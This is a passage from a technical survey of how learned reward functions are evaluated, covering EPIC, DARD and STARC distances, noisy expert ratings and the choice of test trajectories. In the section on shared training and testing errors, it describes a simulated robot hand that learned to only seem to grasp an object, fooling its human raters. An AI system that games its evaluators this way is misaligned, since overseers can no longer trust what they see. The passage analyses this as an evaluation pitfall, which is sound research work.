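$m_T(x)$ is now the average reward for a step from $x$ to a state that could follow it, according to a model of the environment. $q_T(s,s')$ is the average reward for a step from a state that could follow $s$ to a state that could follow $s'$. The shaping still cancels. $q_T$ can still pair two states that don't quite follow one another, but the pair is close to a real step.

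Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a simulated arm reaching for a target. They trained one reward function directly on reward values and another on comparisons that a known reward function had generated:

| Trained on | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored 82.4. EPIC places the worse reward function closer to the true reward, while DARD ranks the two correctly. But DARD's two distances are close together given how different the policies were, so it would be hard to tell from a distance of 0.06 alone whether a reward function was good enough.

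A further test supports the explanation about impossible steps. The researchers trained another reward function on reward values, this time for randomly recombined transitions like those EPIC uses. The EPIC distance fell to 0.027, but the resulting policy was no better.

DARD assumes that the environment will work the same way after testing, so unlike EPIC, it does not cover changed conditions. It is also unreliable when neighbouring steps have almost identical rewards, for example when a robot acts many times a second and its reward is the distance to a goal. The differences that DARD compares are then so small that noise in the learned reward function can exceed them.

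### STARC: limits in both directions

EPIC's theorem shows that a small distance is enough for low regret when coverage is good, but not that a large distance means high regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee the latter for every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on the state, all policies do equally well, so regret is always zero.

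*STARC* (2023) gets around this by using the transition probabilities of one particular environment. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and covers a family of distances, all calculated in a similar way. One version starts by adjusting each reward function with the help of a fixed policy $\pi$:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

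$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and the average is over the states that can follow action $a$. The result is how much better or worse $a$ is than what $\pi$ would do on average. In the environment where nothing the agent does matters, this result is zero everywhere, so the distance between any two reward functions is also zero, as it should be.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) then scales the adjusted functions to the same size by dividing each by its length as a vector. It measures their difference as half the distance between the scaled functions, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Apart from centring and weighting, this is the same calculation as EPIC's, so the important difference is in the adjustment.

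Skalse (2025), in a summary that shares the paper's title, explains the two guarantees. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected returns under $R_1$ and $R_2$. Suppose an agent switches from policy $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly. The loss under $R_1$ then has an upper limit:

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1, R_2)$$

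There is also always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least the same expression with a smaller constant $L$ in place of $U$. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. The distance is exactly zero when the two functions put all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both guarantees differs from a STARC distance by at most constant factors.

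These guarantees are stronger than EPIC's, but they depend on the constants. With $U = 10$, for instance, a distance of 0.1 would allow the worst possible loss. The worst case may also be a switch that no learning algorithm would make. The distance has to be recalculated if the environment changes, because it is computed from one environment's transition probabilities.

### Which changes leave a ranking alone

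A trajectory ranking has some of the same protection without any adjustment. Positive rescaling keeps the order of the returns, and shaping bonuses cancel except at the two ends of a trajectory. With discounting, the shaped return is

$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Trajectories with the same start therefore keep their order if they also have the same value of $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H)$. Recordings that end in different places can break this condition. Suppose one recording shows the whole trip over the laptop, with a return of −13, and another shows only the first five steps of the level trip around it, with a return of −5. If the potential is 0 at the start, 40 at the far end and 25 where the second recording stops, the returns with $\gamma = 1$ become 27 and 20, and the order reverses. The best complete trip doesn't change, because the return of every complete trip rises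 by 40.

With discounting, shaping can change the ranking of recordings of different lengths even if they start and end in the same states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the eight-step trip around the laptop has a return of −5.7, and the five-step trip over it has a return of −10.3 if the third and fourth steps are above the laptop. The same potential adds 17.2 to the longer trip and 23.6 to the shorter one, giving 11.5 and 13.4. The ranking reverses because the recordings stop on arrival. If they continued with the arm at rest, the shaping reward would be −4 at each further step, and the bonus would eventually disappear.

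Adding a constant to every reward can change how trajectories rank. Subtracting 2 per step turns undiscounted returns of −8 and −13 into −24 and −23, which reverses their order because the better trip is longer. If all recordings have the same number of steps, the constant doesn't change the ranking.

The invariance theorem for TAC avoids these problems by assuming an infinite horizon. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that under this assumption, TAC is unaffected by every potential shaping if and only if the two options in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states, though this distribution may differ between pairs. TAC is also unaffected by positive rescaling. Real recordings end, however, and the grid world in that paper's user study stopped after 200 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return would still include 13% of the final state's potential.

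Skalse and colleagues reach a similar result for whole trajectories. The order of trajectories stays the same if the reward function is multiplied by a positive constant, shaped with a potential that is equal at every possible starting state, or changed in any way on unreachable transitions. Preferences between gambles over trajectories determine the reward function up to exactly these changes. Rankings of the trajectories alone can leave more undetermined, which is why the car's crash penalty looked adequate until the test included a gamble.

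Ranking trajectories can also reveal differences that STARC distance doesn't measure. Suppose a vase lands upright half the time, whatever the arm does. One reward function gives 10 if it lands upright and 0 if it falls, and another does the opposite. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so their STARC distance is zero, but they rank recordings of the two outcomes in opposite orders. Comparison with an expert's ranking would immediately show that the second function is wrong. The error is harmless in that environment, but it would become serious if a better gripper gave the arm control over how the vase lands.

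The measures differ in what they ignore:

| Measure | Positive rescaling | Potential shaping | Size of gaps, if the order stays the same | Also ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@k | Ignored | Ignored if starts, ends and lengths match | Ignored in returns, counted in expert scores | Order below place $k$ |
| 0-1 loss | Ignored | Ignored if they match within each pair | Ignored | How strong each preference was |
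| Log-likelihood | Counted | Ignored if they match within each pair | Counted | Anything added equally to both returns in a pair |
| TAC | Ignored | Ignored if they match within each pair | Ignored | Whether an error is near the top or the bottom |
| EPIC | Ignored | Always ignored | Counted | Errors on transitions it never samples |

Matching lengths matter only with discounting, and the entry for log-likelihood assumes a fixed temperature.

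### Comparing weights or comparing results

When a robot's reward function is a weighted sum of features, researchers can compare the learned weights with the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review such measures and contrast them with measures of the reward that the robot earns. The most common measure of weights is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights $w'$ and the user's weights $w$:

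$$\alpha = \frac{w' \cdot w}{\lVert w' \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}$$

A common measure is relative reward. The robot plans the best trajectory for the learned weights, and the researcher divides the user's reward for that trajectory by the user's reward for the best possible one. If rewards are negative, the researcher inverts the ratio so that 1 is still the perfect score.

One of their examples shows how each measure can mislead. A wheeled robot has to choose how tightly to turn, and the user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Two estimates are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions:

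| Learned weights | Alignment | Relative reward, first task | Relative reward, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Alignment cannot distinguish between the two estimates, although the first produces a better path in the first task. Relative reward does distinguish between them in that task, and it favours the first. But someone who chose the first estimate for that reason would get the worse path in the second task, which differs only in the robot's destination.

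Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that for any alignment below 1, however close, there is no limit to how much reward the robot can lose. Suppose two movements differ by 3 in one feature and by −2.5 in another. The user's weights of 0.5 and 0.5 value the first movement 0.25 higher, but learned weights of 0.4 and 0.6 value it 0.3 lower, so the robot picks the wrong one. If the feature differences are a thousand times larger, the loss is 250 and the alignment is still 0.98. They also prove that a relative reward close to 1 in training does not guarantee a relative reward above 0 in some other task.

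The first result is less worrying for a particular robot, because its features have a limited range. The loss is at most the distance between the two weight vectors multiplied by the distance between the two movements' features. So if the weights also have a fixed scale, close weights do guarantee a small loss.

The researchers also checked how often the measures disagree in practice, using a navigation robot, a simulated car and an arm that serves drinks. They drew 100 random sets of weights at a time, treated some as users' preferences and the others as what a robot had learned, and compared them. The average correlation between alignment and relative reward was between 0.41 and 0.45 for the three robots, and some individual correlations were negative. Relative reward in one task correlated with relative reward in another at 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks.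 These correlations may not apply to the estimates a decent learning algorithm would produce, because those would all have fairly high alignment, whereas random weights are often far from the user's.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which simulated users moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one of two drives. The rewards learned from 20 well-chosen questions had an average alignment of only 0.86, but a relative reward of about 1. Many different weights can lead a planner to the same best trajectory, so the remaining errors in the weights made almost no difference to the driving, though they could still matter on another road.

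### Comparing steps or whole trajectories

Even with a known reward function, researchers have to decide whether to compare single steps or whole trajectories. In the egg carton example, a normal step is worth −1, a tilted step −4 and a step above the laptop −5. Suppose a learned reward function assigns them −1, −2 and −2.2 instead. It ranks the three kinds of step correctly, but it gives the trip over the laptop a return of −7.4 and the level trip around it −8. The wrong trip ranks first because the function underestimates how much worse the bad steps are than normal ones.

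Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, therefore report the two kinds of agreement separately. Their system learns from simulated teachers who want different things, such as speed and low energy use, and fits one reward function to each teacher's comparisons. For single states, they calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the learned and true rewards. For whole trajectories, they run the trained policies and calculate Kendall's tau-b on the plain returns and TAC on the discounted ones. On a one-legged hopping robot, the two kinds of agreement favour different methods:

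| Method | Spearman, single states | TAC, whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| LEMUR | 0.945 | 0.856 |
| FPbRL, which aims for fairness between teachers | 0.648 | 0.933 |
| PbMORL, which pools the teachers' comparisons | 0.512 | 0.343 |

FPbRL is much worse than LEMUR at ordering single states, yet it has a higher TAC (0.933 against 0.856). Errors on single steps can cancel over a whole trajectory. But LEMUR trains only six policies, and if each contributes one trajectory, there are just 15 pairs per teacher. Ordering one more pair correctly for one of the two teachers would then raise the average TAC by 0.07, nearly the whole difference between the two methods. The gap between FPbRL and PbMORL is more convincing because it is large.

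Adikari and colleagues use the correlation for single states as their primary measure because, they argue, comparisons determine rewards only up to a change that preserves their order. The egg example contradicts this, since its step rewards keep their order but a person comparing the two trips would choose differently from the learned reward function. Correlations on single steps also change with potential shaping, which EPIC removes before comparing steps. Agreement over whole trajectories seems the better primary measure when the reward function is learned from comparisons of behaviour.

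### When nobody knows the true reward

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* objects that EPIC and DARD need a true reward function, which people usually don't have when they need to learn one. Gleave and colleagues agree that comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and suggest two substitutes.

When the true reward is unknown, one option is to train a stand-in for it on a large set of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned function is 0.10 from the stand-in, the learned function is at most 0.15 from the true reward. However, confirming the 0.05 requires access to the true reward, or at least to reliable samples of it. A researcher who has only human labels must again decide how far to trust them.

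The other is to compare reward functions learned in different ways and look for a large group that agree, since agreement is some evidence that they are right. But reward functions learned from the same people may share the same mistakes. A distance of zero between two reward functions shows that they are equivalent, but people may still disapprove of the behaviour they reward.

Wilde and colleagues faced this problem when they moved from simulated users to real ones. In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, people taught a robot arm to serve a drink, sometimes with a slider and sometimes by choosing between two movements or calling them about equal. The researchers could not calculate alignment or relative reward because they did not know the participants' true weights. They instead measured the log-likelihood of ten further slider answers from each person. This measure cannot be interpreted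 directly in terms of behaviour, and it penalises wrong predictions only lightly when people's answers are noisy.

They also showed each participant the best movement according to the learned reward function and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. Log-likelihood, which measures how well people's answers are predicted, was clearly higher after slider feedback than after choices in both studies (p < 0.001), but the ratings showed no significant difference.

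## How far expert scores can be trusted

In one study, people taught a robot arm to serve drinks and then rated the movements it had learned from them. When researchers test a reward function against expert scores, the expert is usually not the person who taught the robot. A low score may mean that the robot learned badly, that the teacher and the expert want different things, or that the expert would have given a higher score on another day.

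### Users who disagreed with the expert

Jain and colleagues ran a user study alongside their tests on expert labels. Seven undergraduates with no connection to the project trained the robots, five on grocery checkout and two on household tasks. For each of ten tasks, each user corrected the robot until its top-ranked movement was satisfactory. In the grocery setting, this took about five corrections and five and a half minutes per task. The users then used a 1-to-5 scale to rate movements from their own training, from the other users' training, and from Oracle-svm, the system trained on the expert's labels.

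| Grocery user | Own results | Others' results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

The average absolute difference between users' scores for their own results and for other people's is 0.6, which Jain and colleagues take to mean that preferences varied, "but only marginally". The average with signs kept is 0.24, because users 1 and 4 preferred other people's results to their own. Given how much the scores varied over ten tasks, chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 even if everyone had the same taste. Only user 3's difference is clearly larger than chance would explain.

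Users 4 and 5 gave Oracle-svm low scores, which Jain and colleagues see as a possible mismatch between these two users and the expert. Both users may instead have been strict, since they also gave the lowest scores to their own results. User 4 was supposed to keep correcting until satisfied, but rated the results 3.0 on average. Either this user gave up on some tasks or a 3 meant "good enough". Nobody knows whether the expert used the grade that way.

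The study also gives the expert's labels some support. Users made about five corrections before they rated their own robot above Oracle-svm, and the crossover came at about the same point in the nDCG test on the expert's labels.

Jain and colleagues want the robot to learn the "preferences of user and not the expert", but their main results measure agreement with an expert. They define an expert user as someone who can demonstrate the best trajectory, such as a helicopter pilot. That skill matters for questions of fact, such as how close a knife can safely pass to a person, but it gives nobody authority over how high a shopper wants the eggs carried. For a personal robot, the natural reference is the owner's ratings, given after training, of movements the robot has not yet shown.

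When a robot serves many people, there is no single owner to ask how it should behave. Casper and colleagues cite work on language models in which annotators agreed with each other and with researchers 63% to 77% of the time. They object that current methods treat such differences as noise and so favor the majority's preferences. Testing against one expert's labels has a further weakness, because that expert may not share the majority's view.

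### Agreement between trained raters

Jain and colleagues did not measure agreement between raters, so the closest evidence comes from surgery. Raters often score recordings of robot-assisted surgery with the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS). They grade skills such as depth perception, efficiency and force control from 1 to 5, with written descriptions for grades 1, 3 and 5.

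In *Objective assessment of intraoperative skills for robot-assisted partial nephrectomy (RAPN)* (Farinha, Breda et al., 2023), two experienced surgeons scored 24 recordings of kidney operations. They had first trained for eight hours and practised until they agreed at least 80% of the time. Their agreement on GEARS then averaged 44%, ranging from 0 to 80%. On a checklist of specific steps and errors, each of which either happened or didn't, their agreement was at least 90%. *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics* (Gómez Ruiz, Tou et al., 2022) found similar results for 20 rectal operations, with 49% agreement on GEARS and 94% on its checklist.

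Both studies measure agreement as the number of agreements divided by agreements plus disagreements. This measure counts a 4 against a 5 and a 1 against a 5 equally as disagreements. If one rater always scores one grade lower than the other, their agreement is zero, even though they rank every surgeon identically. The 44% agreement is therefore less alarming for a test of ranking than it looks.

The checklist's advantage is also smaller than it looks, because neither study corrects for chance agreement. The rectal checklist contains 203 possible errors, of which a novice made about 24. Two people who ticked errors at random at that rate would agree on about 79% of the items, counting those that neither ticked. Two people who picked from five grades at random would agree 20% of the time. The checklist is probably more reliable, but the uncorrected figures exaggerate the difference. Although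 raters disagreed on GEARS scores, the scores did separate experienced surgeons from novices in the rectal study, where the experienced group scored 35% higher. In the kidney study the difference was 19% and not statistically significant.

Expertise clearly helped in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023), which had two experienced surgeons and 149 laypeople score 45 recordings from a simulator. The reliability between raters was 0.61 for the surgeons and 0.29 for the laypeople. The surgeons could tell novices from experienced operators, though not from an intermediate group. The laypeople could tell novices from experienced operators in only one of three parts of the operation. When asked whether they would trust the operator with their own surgery, the laypeople said yes for 49% of the novices'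 recordings and 52% of the experienced surgeons'. However, one of the two surgeons rating the recordings tended to score several points lower than the other on a scale from 5 to 25, so with a fixed pass mark, some results would have depended on who was rating.

High agreement doesn't guarantee useful scores, however. Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the evaluators*, sent 70 recordings of gallbladder and hernia operations to a company whose trained non-experts score videos with GEARS. The company reported reliability above 0.9 but did not disclose the data. Surgeons in training scored almost the same as practising surgeons, averaging 20.21 points against 20.25 for gallbladder operations and 20.45 against 20.46 for hernia repairs. Raters who give nearly everyone about 4 out of 5 can agree closely without distinguishing stronger surgeons from weaker ones. The scores did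 correlate with the number of operations a surgeon had performed (0.65 and 0.54), but among surgeons with fewer than 50 operations the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.21.

These scores may have been right and the two groups similarly skilled. The trainees were senior, the operations were routine, and both groups took about the same time. Any human score is hard to validate this way because experience is only a proxy for skill. When scores don't match experience, the problem could lie with the scores or with the proxy.

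### The ceiling that noise imposes

Rater error limits how well any reward function can appear to do. Suppose the expert's score is $l = t + e$, where $t$ is the trajectory's true quality and $e$ is an error unrelated to it. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Two raters whose errors are independent and equally large will correlate with each other at $\rho$, which is how researchers can estimate it without knowing $t$. Now take a perfect reward function, one that outputs $t$ itself. Its covariance with the scores is $\mathrm{Var}(t)$, and dividing by both standard deviations gives

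$$\mathrm{corr}(t, l) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

With a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect reward function correlates with the scores at only 0.71. Averaging the scores of $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$, so the reliability becomes

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Three raters with a reliability of 0.5 each have a joint reliability of 0.75, which raises the ceiling to 0.87.

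| Reliability of one rater | Ceiling, 1 rater | Ceiling, 3 raters | Ceiling, 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The agreement rates of 44% and 49% from the surgical studies can't be used in this formula because they are not correlations. Olsen and colleagues report a value of 0.61, which can be used with some care. They label it $\alpha$, which suggests Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of all the raters' combined score. If so, the ceiling is 0.78 for the average of the two surgeons' scores, and a single surgeon's scores have a reliability of about 0.44 and a ceiling of 0.66.

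A reported correlation should be judged against the highest value that the reliability of the human ratings allows. TrustRoboReward's comparisons correlated with human ratings at 0.55. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.5, a perfect model would have reached only about 0.71, so 0.55 would be a better result than it first appears.

Reliability also depends on how much the trajectories vary in quality. If a rater's errors and the true quality both have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.5. If the quality has a variance of 3, the same rater has a reliability of 0.75. Robot movements that range from spilling the water to carrying it perfectly are probably easier to rate consistently than operations by qualified surgeons, so the surgical figures may understate reliability for robots. But the surgeons who gave the ratings had hours of training and written descriptions of the grades, which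 may have made their ratings more reliable.

The relevant measure of reliability depends on whose judgement the reward function should capture. An expert might consistently mark down fast movements. If the reward function should model that expert, the habit is part of $t$, and the ceiling depends on how closely the expert's scores agree when they rate the same trajectories again. If it should model what people in general want, the habit is part of $e$, and the ceiling depends on how closely different people's scores agree. Ratings from a single expert can be used to estimate only the first kind of agreement.

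Pairwise tests have a ceiling too. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users compared the behaviour of simulated robots whose true reward was known. With the standard interface, which shows two clips at a time, 12.8% of their preferences contradicted it. With an interface for exploring whole groups of clips, the figure was 10.8%. A perfect reward function tested on the first set of preferences would score 87.2%. More generally, if labels are wrong at a rate $\epsilon$, independently of the model's own mistakes, then

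$$\tau_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2\epsilon)\,\tau_{\text{true}}$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau without ties. At 12.8%, every tau shrinks by about a quarter. The better of two models still comes out ahead on average, but the gap between them is narrower, so the researcher needs more labels to see it.

nDCG has no such simple formula, but an example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a task has five equally excellent movements, and a slightly erratic expert labels them 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4. A perfect reward function has no reason to choose one over another, and its average nDCG@1 is 0.88. The Trajectory Preference Perceptron got .89 in the grocery tasks. It may have been close to the best attainable score or some way short of it, and without repeated ratings nobody can say. Independent noise can't plausibly explain its lead over the manual planner, though, which got .57 on the same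 labels.

### Ratings or comparisons?

If ratings are this noisy, researchers could ask for comparisons instead. Casper and colleagues list several reasons: people often don't know how to put a number on success, rating takes more mental effort than comparing, annotators agree less with one another when rating, and the order of the examples biases their scores. A Likert scale simplifies the task, but a ranking learned from it can be the reverse of the true one if the usual assumptions fail.

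Likert scores from different raters can reverse a preference that the raters share. For example, two raters might both prefer trajectory A to trajectory B, but the strict one would score them 3 and 2, and the lenient one 5 and 4. If the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, then A gets 3 and B gets 4. Comparisons avoid this because each rater sees both trajectories, and having every rater score every trajectory avoids it too.

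One rater's standards can also shift over time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* calls this "response shift", a term from research on patients' reports of their own health. White and colleagues warn that ratings may also become inconsistent as the rater's attention fades. A drifting standard adds noise if the trajectories come in random order, but it biases the comparison between two robots if the rater sees all of one robot's movements in the morning and all of the other's in the afternoon.

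The evidence on effort is less favourable to comparisons than Casper and colleagues suggest. The twenty participants in White and colleagues' study found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. However, they liked the two methods equally well, and one preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. Participants gave ratings faster than comparisons, partly because each comparison required watching two clips. They got through more clips per minute when comparing, about 17 against 14 when rating. The clips lasted only one or two seconds, so the result may not apply to an expert who rates long movements.

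In the user study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, participants reported an average workload of only 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study had no comparison condition, so this shows that rating is manageable but not that it is easier than the alternatives. Participants often gave different ratings to movements with similar built-in rewards. This could be rater error, or participants may have cared about something the built-in reward leaves out.

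A more serious worry is that the two formats may give different answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for pairs of chatbot answers, with ratings from 1 to 7. They converted the ratings into preferences and checked these against the direct comparisons on 500 pairs. The two contradicted each other in 59.4% of cases:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
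| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the contradictions involve a tie in one format, which is a mild disagreement. But among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, about a third had different winners.

The difference in format does not explain all of this inconsistency, because people also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule gives 63.1% for the table above. Ratings and comparisons therefore agreed about as well as different people's comparisons did, which suggests that ordinary disagreement between people accounts for much of the inconsistency.

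There are also signs of a real difference in what people attend to. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while those who rated the answers separately marked it down for its density. Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with a language model supplying both kinds of feedback. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot. People then judged the picks against a reference model's answers, in both formats. The table gives the gain in win rate over unselected answers, in percentage points:

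| Reward model trained on | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Each reward model does relatively better when the test uses its own format. The test covered 553 instructions, so each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, and the second column therefore shows no real difference. The first column is more persuasive, and a language model acting as judge produced the same pattern. A fair comparison of two methods should therefore use both formats, or one that neither method used for training. The result against Oracle-svm looks stronger by this standard, because the robot that learned from corrections overtook it in Oracle-svm's own format.

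### Mistakes that training and testing share

Independent errors shrink the differences between models but rarely reverse them. Errors that occur in both training and testing are more dangerous. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, where it only seemed to grasp the object, and the people could not tell the difference.

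Suppose researchers test two reward functions on 100 pairs of such videos, and in 20 pairs a false grasp looks better than a real one. The first function rewards the appearance of grasping and agrees with the raters on all 100 pairs. The second rewards actual grasping and agrees on 80, so the test wrongly favours the first. More raters would not help, because they would all see the same misleading videos. They would agree closely, and the calculated noise ceiling would be close to 1.

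Casper and colleagues warn about correlated failures in training and evaluation. Their warning concerns trained policies, but the same reasoning applies to ranking recorded trajectories whenever the test raters share the blind spots of the people who gave the training feedback. Keeping the test trajectories out of training doesn't remove these shared blind spots. Rating more carefully may not be enough either, since Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a language model.

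Researchers can check expert scores against information the raters did not have. For the robot hand, this could come from a second camera or a sensor that registers whether the object has left the table. For the egg carton, someone could open it and count the broken eggs. Such checks cover only the part of the task that a researcher can define in advance, but they can still expose a reward function that favors what looks good to the raters over success at the task.

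Ovinnikov, Beuret and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamentals of Arthroscopic Surgery Training and beyond*, illustrate how hard it is to find an independent judge. They used learned reward functions to score people on a simulator for keyhole surgery on joints. In one task, steering an angled camera, two experts got average scores of 0.73 and 0.72, and three novices got 0.62, 0.52 and 0.37. The learned reward function correctly ranked the experts above the novices.

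This is encouraging but weak evidence. A random ordering of five people puts the two experts on top one time in ten. Sorting the five by how long they took gives the same order, so the reward function may reward little more than speed. It was also trained on demonstrations by a virtual agent that Ovinnikov and colleagues had trained on a hand-written reward, so the close match between the learned and hand-written scores partly results from that training.

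Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that no known measure captures everything relevant about a person's performance, and they leave validation by an independent expert to future work. They cite two rating protocols for this purpose, one of which is GEARS. Trained surgeons disagreed so often when using GEARS that the validation would need several experts.

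## Which trajectories to test on

Expert scores test a reward function only on the trajectories that the experts rated, even if the scores contain no errors. A reward function could rank 60 careful trips with the egg carton perfectly and still give its highest return to flinging the carton across the table, because nobody flings it in any of the 60 trips. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. Agreement with a reference depends on the model, the scoring rule and the set of pairs, so a percentage means little without a description of the pairs. On RewardBench, a collection of paired chatbot answers, models tend to agree with the reference on code, but less so on adversarial prompts, refusals and safety.

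### Where the trajectories come from

Jain and colleagues generated candidate movements with a planner that grows random paths until one reaches the goal. Because such a planner can return many similar paths, they added obstacles to the scene, including some that blocked paths already found, and randomly varied how strongly the planner steered toward the goal. These candidates suit a robot that will later choose among paths from the same planner. But the planner produces only collision-free paths that reach the goal, so the test can't show how the learned reward function would score a path with a collision.

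Trajectories can also come from partly trained agents, as in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, and these range from clumsy to skilled. But they depend on the reward the agent was learning from, because an agent that learns from the true reward makes different mistakes from one that learns from a flawed reward. If each method is tested on trajectories from its own training, as in the comparison of R4 with PEBBLE, the two scores come from different test sets.

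Researchers can also generate test trajectories by adding random actions to a good policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made a trained policy act at random with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Average performance falls as the probability rises, so the set covers a wide range of quality. But most of the bad trajectories are bad in the same way, because the robot is moving at random. They seldom show a robot carrying out a bad plan well, as a policy trained on a wrong reward function would.

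Imagined trajectories could fill such gaps. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* presents a method called EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which uses them for training. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a few features of the task and a plausible range for each. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. An imagined trajectory consists only of a total for each feature, drawn at random from its range. A labeller states a preference between two such trajectories, which differ in at most two features. The algorithm picks pairs on which reward functions that fit the earlier preferences disagree.

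The test of EARS uses 500 real trajectories, saved while a policy learned from the true reward. In the runs with simulated human preferences, this test was not fully separate from training, because the researchers labelled the training pairs with a substitute for the true reward function, fitted to the true ranking of all 500 test trajectories. They needed the substitute because the true reward function scores real steps and couldn't label imagined totals. Their other runs avoid this overlap, because a language model labelled the pairs from a written description of the goals. In those runs, EARS reached a TAC of 0.85 on one insulin-dosing task, against 0.27 for a language model that wrote the reward function directly from the same description. EARS did worse than the directly written reward function on one highway task.

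Nobody in that study tested a reward function on imagined trajectories, but doing so would let a researcher combine features that never occur together in recordings. However, many of these combinations would be physically impossible, and the paper does not establish whether people can judge them sensibly.

### Easy pairs and near-equal pairs

Suppose two reward models estimate the quality of trajectories with normally distributed errors. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 for model A and 2 for model B, so A is clearly better. The share of pairs that each puts in the right order depends on how far apart the two trajectories are in true quality:

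| Gap in true quality | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 4 points |
| 2 | 92% | 76% | 16 points |
| 0.2 | 56% | 53% | 3 points |

Model B scores 92% on a test set where nine-tenths of the pairs have a gap of 5 and the rest have a gap of 0.2. Model A scores 60% on a test set with the proportions reversed. Someone who compared the two published figures would choose the wrong model.

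Pairs of medium difficulty separate reward models best. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models for agents that work with images and text, used three small models to sort candidate pairs by difficulty and kept mainly the medium ones. Pairs that were hard for the small models also tended to be hard for other models.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects the pairs of chatbot answers on which two reward models disagree most. This saves labels, since a pair on which both models agree can't show which model is better. But accuracy on these pairs doesn't estimate accuracy in ordinary use. When two models order a pair in opposite ways, exactly one is right, so even two excellent models would average 50% on such pairs.

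### How much the choice changes the result

Gleave and colleagues measured this effect in their maze, where the true reward is known. They compared EPIC with two simpler distances. One of these, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), correlates the returns that two reward functions give to whole trajectories, so it is the closest of the three to a ranking test. The trajectories came from a policy that moved at random, from an expert policy, or from a mixture of the two. Converted from distances back into correlations with the true return, their ERC results are:

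| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | −5.6 |
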